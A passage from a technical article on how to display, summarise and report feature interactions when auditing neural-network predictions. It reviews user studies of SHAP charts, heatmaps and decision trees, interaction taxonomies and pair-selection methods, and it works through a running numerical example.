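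People understood bar charts and waterfall plots about equally well, even on questions about adding scores, where the waterfall plot should have had an advantage. Force plots did worse in the first experiment. The difference was less clear in the second, which used redesigned versions. Visual skill and knowledge of AI made little difference to which chart worked best. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

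One of their side findings matters more for interactions. When participants were asked how the predicted price would change if a certain input increased, 91% said that it would rise or that it would fall, although the charts don't show this. In the running example with a baseline of zero, x1 = −0.5 has a score of 0.25, yet a small increase in x1 lowers the output. For a product, the effect also depends on the other input. If x2 and x3 are both −0.5, each has a positive score of 0.125, but raising either one lowers the output. People can therefore read the simplest chart correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from it. An auditor could add a bar for the pair, but the experiments don't show whether people would understand it.

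Network plots, which the software package shapiq offers for Shapley interaction scores, draw each input as a dot and each pair's score as a line between two dots. Thicker lines mean larger scores, and colour shows the sign. For the prediction at x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5, with baselines of zero and Shapley-Taylor scores, the plot would have a single line, between x2 and x3, with a score of 0.4. The dots for x1 and x4 would have scores of 0.25 and 0.05, and those for x2 and x3 zero. Of these displays, only the network plot shows at a glance which inputs interact. It doesn't show how they interact, since the line would look the same if both inputs had to exceed some threshold to have any effect. With 30 inputs there are up to 435 lines, so the auditor usually has to leave out the weak ones.

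### Curves compared with decision trees

Tan and colleagues also tested whether people understand additive explanations better than non-additive ones. They recruited 50 people who knew some machine learning and showed each person one description of the bike-rental network. Some saw a separate curve for each input, which leaves out interactions. Others saw a decision tree, which can express interactions by splitting on temperature only after splitting on the hour. Twelve saw a short list of rules or a simple linear model. The table shows the results for the curves and the trees.

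| | Five curves | Tree with four levels | Two curves | Tree with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two inputs correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Described higher demand in the rush hour | 42% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change at 11 o'clock | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

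Tan and colleagues conclude that people could make better use of additive explanations. That is fair for ranking inputs and noticing patterns, but participants weren't asked whether two inputs interact, and none of them saw a heatmap. The closest question was about the effect of temperature at a particular hour, and people did far better on it with the small tree than with the curves. This may be because the numbers are printed on a tree, while people have to estimate a curve's values from the axis.

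The people with curves were also reading a simplified account of the network. Adding heatmaps for pairs of features lowered the error of the additive imitation from 0.98 to 0.60, so interactions mattered. The CALM paper's curves for similar bike data show why: working days have two rush-hour peaks, while days off have one broad peak around midday. Someone who correctly reads a single curve for the hour would therefore expect a rush hour on Sunday.

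### Why the heatmap results seem to conflict

Doctors correctly judged 83% of statements about charts, half or nearly half of which concerned heatmaps. Few lay participants in the EUCA study could read a heatmap, and participants in the CALM study answered 34% of questions correctly. The most important difference is the task. Each statement the doctors judged concerned one chart, and they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The CALM study used multiple-choice questions that required people to combine a curve with several heatmaps and work out a change.

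The functions also differed in complexity. In the paper's GA2M, one curve and seven heatmaps together show the effect of the hour. Going from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals for the middle 90% of records, depending on the other inputs. Hegselmann and colleagues picked charts with relevant medical content from a model with 34 heatmaps, many of which showed only a weak signal.

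Differences between readers probably explain part of the EUCA result, since the doctors had a training video and could hover over a chart to read exact values. A lack of expertise alone doesn't explain the low scores in the CALM study, where self-rated experts did no better with heatmaps than everyone else. Together, the studies suggest that educated people with some training can read a single, reasonably simple heatmap but often fail when they have to add several charts together.

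The samples are too small to support a stronger conclusion. In the CALM study, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers to the question about the fall of 50 rentals runs from roughly 4% to 30% for heatmaps and from 23% to 59% for conditional curves, so most readers may get it wrong even with the better display. All five experts in the FINCH study struggled with the interaction view, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to all. The doctors gave 360 answers, but even if these were independent and evenly divided between curves and heatmaps, chance alone could produce a gap of eight percentage points. Because the answers came from only twelve people responding to the same statements, they carry less information than independent answers would, and the study could easily have missed a real difference.

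None of these studies tested plots of individual lines, coloured SHAP dependence plots or network plots. They also don't show whether several displays together would help. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) reports that machine-learning experts made better and more confident decisions about predictions of kidney injury as they saw additional complementary charts. However, each participant saw the additional charts later, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the task.

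For a single important interaction, a reasonable choice is a line chart of the network's own output at a few fixed values of the second input. For x2·x3, the auditor could plot the average output against x2 with x3 held at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives one falling line, one flat line and one rising line. Analysts can read this chart without using a colour scale or adding charts together, and the CALM study gives some indirect support for it. Before an analyst uses the chart to make decisions, the auditor should check that they understand it, for example by asking how the output changes when x2 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while x3 is −0.5. The correct answer is −0.3, and an analyst who answers 0.3 has probably read the wrong line.

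## Summarising interactions in words, single scores and short lists

Few analysts will read more than a handful of charts, so the auditor usually has to summarise the interactions that aren't charted in a ranking, a short list or a sentence. Any of these summaries can hide an interaction that the network relies on heavily.

### Folding an interaction into single scores or listing it

The most compact option includes each interaction in the scores of its inputs, as the Shapley value does. In the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, the product x2·x3 is 0.4 at x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5, so each of the two inputs receives 0.2. The alternative is to list the pair separately. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this with SHAP interaction values, which divide a pair's effect equally between its two inputs and treat the rest of each input's Shapley value as its main effect. The main effect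 of x2 is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the analyst can see that x2 has no effect of its own.

Folding gives one score per input, and the scores still add up to the prediction. This is enough for an analyst who only wants to know which inputs to examine first. Listing shows which inputs work together, but a complete list is far too long, since 30 inputs have over a billion subsets. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, propose a compromise that groups inputs with significant interactions and gives each group one score. With baselines of zero, the running example would need only three scores: 0.25 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and x3 together, and 0.05 for x4. As with Archipelago's group scores, though, an analyst can't tell from these how much of the 0.4 comes from the interaction.

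Folding can also make a large interaction disappear from a global ranking. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that a main effect and an interaction can cancel inside a Shapley value, and gives the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 as an example. If each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance, and baselines are drawn from the data, the Shapley value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2.

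| x1 | x2 | Output | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average absolute score is 1 for each input. The plain sum x1 + x2 gives the same averages, so the ranking does not show the interaction, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. If the auditor lists the pair separately, its average absolute score is 2, twice that of either main effect. Absolute values are needed here because 2·x1·x2 averages zero.

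### What averages over many people leave out

SHAP software usually ranks inputs globally by their average absolute score. All ten developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) used this ranking. The paper compares the average with three other summaries on US census data: the full range of an input's scores, the range without the top and bottom 5%, and the share of people for whom the input is among the top three. Capital gain came third by average but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a lower average than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss was eighth by average but second by range.

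Such averages give little weight to interactions that affect few people. If an interaction raises the risk of default by 30 percentage points for 1% of applicants, its average is 0.3 points, and it ranks below an input that shifts everybody's risk by one point. Auditors should therefore report how many people an interaction affects, and by how much, alongside its average size.

Showing several rankings seems to make people more careful. Seven of the developers saw all four rankings and became less certain of their initial, simple account of the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, but the developers also worried about the time it would take in their own work.

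### Naming the kind of interaction

Some auditors name interactions by their sign. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) calls positive interactions synergistic and negative ones suppressive. But the sign depends on the baseline, and the paper's formula also reverses the sign of the usual second difference. The formula takes the joint effect of two inputs and subtracts the effect of each one measured while the other keeps its real value. For x2·x3 at 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.4, so a pure product would count as suppressive.

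A taxonomy from August 2026 is more useful. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a person with rows drawn from the data and calculates three average effects for each input:

- the standalone effect, from giving a row the person's value for this input only
- the in-context effect, from replacing this input in the person's record with the row's value, and subtracting the new output from the original one
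- the effect of the rest, from giving a row all the person's values except this input.

The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. It is the second difference between the input and all the other inputs taken together. The three effects determine one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both the standalone and in-context effects are negligible |
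| Standalone | The two effects are about the same |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs |
| Amplified | The effect is larger in context |
| Redundant | The effect is smaller in context, and the other inputs alone supply at least half of what is lost |
| Gated | The effect is smaller in context, and the other inputs do not make up for it |

By default, an effect is negligible if it is at most a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output.

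The labels "redundant" and "gated" distinguish cases that have identical interaction scores. Suppose a bank's model uses two warning signs, a missed payment and high debt, and each occurs independently in half of all applicants. In the redundant case, the model rejects anyone with either sign, and the applicant has both. In the gated case, the model rejects only people with both signs, and the applicant has a missed payment but low debt.

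| | Either sign is enough | Both signs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with neither input revealed | 75% | 25% |
| With only the payment record revealed | 100% | 50% |
| With only the debt revealed | 100% | 0% |
| With both revealed | 100% | 0% |
| Interaction score | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of revealing the debt alone | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label for the missed payment | Redundant | Gated |

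In the first version, the high debt substitutes for the missed payment, so catching up on payments won't help unless the debt falls too. In the second, the low debt cancels the effect of the missed payment, so the applicant is safe only while the debt stays low. The applicant can't use an interaction score of −0.25 to tell which of these is true.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on simulated data with known logic. The labels were right in 86–88% of cases overall. They were right in at least 97% of amplified, reversed and standalone cases, but only 76% of gated and 74% of redundant ones. Rules based on an input's own score and the interaction score were right about half the time, and never for gated or redundant cases. The taxonomy's rules were right in 88–91% of cases when applied to Shapley interaction scores, with the total score of all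 other inputs as the effect of the rest. The improvement therefore comes from the rules, and an auditor who already has Shapley interaction scores can add the labels without a new scoring method.

Oh also reports that labels for trained models matched labels for the true functions 95% of the time. This figure is probably inflated, because many inputs in the simulated functions had no effect and are easy to label. A measure that weights all labels equally gave about 0.85. Agreement also fell to 60–70% when the threshold for "negligible" was ten times lower.

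Applying the taxonomy to a model of medical charges revealed a large standalone effect of smoking and an interaction between smoking and body mass index. The interaction effect averaged +$7,198 for smokers with an index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for smokers with a lower index. If the two groups were equally large, the signed average would be only −$803, and reporting it alone would hide most of the interaction.

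The label "redundant" describes the model's logic, not a correlation between inputs. When one input was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees relied mainly on one of them, and the copy was usually labelled "inactive". The labels also don't show which other input is involved. In the running example, x2 = 0.8 is "amplified" both when x3 is 0.5 and when x3 is −0.5, although x2 has no standalone effect to amplify and its effect points in opposite directions in the two cases. Oh did not test whether the labels help people. An auditor who uses them should add a sentence on which input changes the effect and in which direction.

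### Choosing which pairs to show

Ranking pairs by interaction size puts those that change the output most at the top, but gives no natural cut-off. Ranking by significance provides one, but can put trivial interactions first. For example, an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 is ten standard errors from zero, so it ranks above an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, which is only four. Size is the better criterion for an existing network, where no significance test is necessary.

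Structural rules instead restrict which pairs can appear at all. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, build a network from small subnetworks, one for each input and one for each selected pair, and add up their outputs. Three constraints keep the result readable:

- Sparsity removes effects that contribute little to accuracy.
- Weak heredity admits a pair only if at least one of its inputs has kept its main effect.
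- Marginal clarity discourages an interaction from absorbing a main effect.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023), the first two are hard constraints and marginal clarity is a soft penalty.

Training begins with the main effects alone. The procedure ranks them by variance, adds them one at a time, and keeps the smallest set whose held-out error is within 1% of the best. It then ranks the pairs that heredity allows by how well small decision trees on each pair predict the remaining errors. The best 20 pairs get subnetworks, which the procedure prunes in the same way before retraining everything together.

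On the running example, this procedure would miss the most important effect. With no main effects, the squared error is 0.203. Adding x1 lowers it to 0.114, and then adding x4 lowers it to 0.111. x2 and x3 have no main effects, so the procedure drops both unless random error leads it to keep one. Under heredity, it then considers five of the six possible pairs and excludes x2·x3, the only real interaction, which accounts for 54.6% of the variance.

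Yang and colleagues found that heredity had no significant effect on accuracy in their simulation, but every input in the simulated interactions also had a main effect, so the test couldn't reveal this problem. Sparsity worked well in the same simulation. With 100 inputs and 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net kept the six relevant main effects and both interactions, while a boosted-tree model without pruning kept 100 main effects and 20 interactions. GAMI-Net's lists of interactions were longer on real data, with 8 pairs for predicting whether bank customers would open a deposit and all 20 candidate pairs for predicting bike rentals.

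The penalty for marginal clarity is proportional to the absolute value of

average of h(xj) × f(xj, xk),

where h is the main effect and f the interaction. Suppose a model stores 5·x2 + x2·x3 as a main effect of 4·x2 and an interaction of x2 + x2·x3. The average is then 4/3, and it falls to zero once the extra x2 moves into the main effect. The penalty is weaker than purification, however. If the main effect is x2 and the interaction is x2·x3 + x2² − 1/3, the average is already zero, although x2² belongs in the main effect.

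An auditor can avoid assuming heredity by screening inputs for interactions directly. Oh's method ranks each input by the average absolute size of its interactions with all the others, then scores pairs among the top 12. This screen would keep x2 and x3. In simulations with up to 200 inputs, the top 12 always included all ten interacting inputs, but the five highest-scoring pairs contained only 61–77% of the true pairs, so identifying the pairs was harder than identifying the inputs.

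The list for a single person can be even shorter. In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025) keep a combination only if it is common both across the forest's decision paths and on the paths that this person's record follows. The method also records whether high or low values matter, so the list can include "high debt with low income". Their guarantee covers only effects built from thresholds, not a smooth product like x2·x3.

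Whichever rule the auditor uses, the list should end with the share of the network's variance that the listed effects don't explain. In the GAMI-Net example, an analyst who saw "54.6% unexplained" on the final line would know that something important is missing.

### How data scientists read attribution summaries

Even simple summaries confuse specialists. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model of US incomes, attribution charts and a tutorial. They had planted several problems in the data, and participants noticed an average of 2.5 out of six issues. Only three noticed that education appeared in two columns, which splits its importance, and three questioned the arbitrary bins for working hours. The researchers had also set the age of some high earners to 38. One participant saw the resulting spike and, without knowing the reason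 for it, concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, only 1.9% accurately described the score axis on the global charts, and 5.6% did so for charts of single predictions. About half did not understand the axes at all. Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged, so the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but rated it about as ready for use.

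Novices and experts make different mistakes with SHAP. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use it on records of Titanic passengers. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth. One recalled from a chart that men were more likely to survive, while another correctly read that they were less likely to. Experts relied on their own hypotheses and code, and several dismissed SHAP because of problems that came from the data or the model. One expert could not tell whether a score of −0.86 was a slope.

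Novices scored 80.9% on ten questions about the model, and experts scored 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices inspecting the charts more closely, but with so few people it could easily be chance. Neither study asked people to read interaction scores, which are harder to explain than scores for single inputs. An audit should therefore describe in words how the output changes when an input changes, instead of leaving the analyst to work it out from a score.

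### What to report with each interaction

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the grouping of columns, the baseline, the treatment of hidden inputs, the sampling method, the method's mathematical guarantees, uncertainty, sanity checks, a test of accuracy or stability, and known weaknesses. One sanity check is to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the scores change. If the scores barely change, they reveal little about what the network has learned.

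The checklist is for scores of single inputs and has no item for the order of interaction, which is the size of the largest group scored. A report on interactions needs to state the order and name the index, because a pair's score can depend on both.

Uncertainty also needs more care than Sarpong and Commey give it in their example report for a credit model. The report uses 1,000 baseline rows, and if these are a sample of the training data, a different 1,000 would give slightly different scores. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless state that there is no sampling error, because the software computes the scores exactly.

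These are sample entries for the running example, for a prediction at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5:

| | Entry for x1² | Entry for x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction, whatever the other inputs are | Raising x2 raises the output when x3 is positive and lowers it when x3 is negative |
| Example | Raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.39 | Lowering x2 from 0.8 to 0.2 subtracts 0.3 when x3 is 0.5 |
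| Output scale | The network's own output, before and after averaging | The same |
| Baseline | 1,000 values of each input, drawn independently from its column | The same |
| Grouping of columns | x1 is one column, and the network squares it | x2 and x3 are one column each, and the network multiplies them |
| Order | Main effect, with no interactions | Interaction of two inputs, with no main effects and no larger interactions |
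| Share of variance | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| Score for this prediction | −0.083 ± 0.018 | 0.40 ± 0.04 for the pair (Shapley-Taylor) |

The ranges are 95% intervals for the error from drawing 1,000 baseline values. They don't cover how much retraining the network would change the scores, which a scientist would also need to report. Without the example, an analyst could easily think the negative score for x1 means that raising x1 lowers the output.
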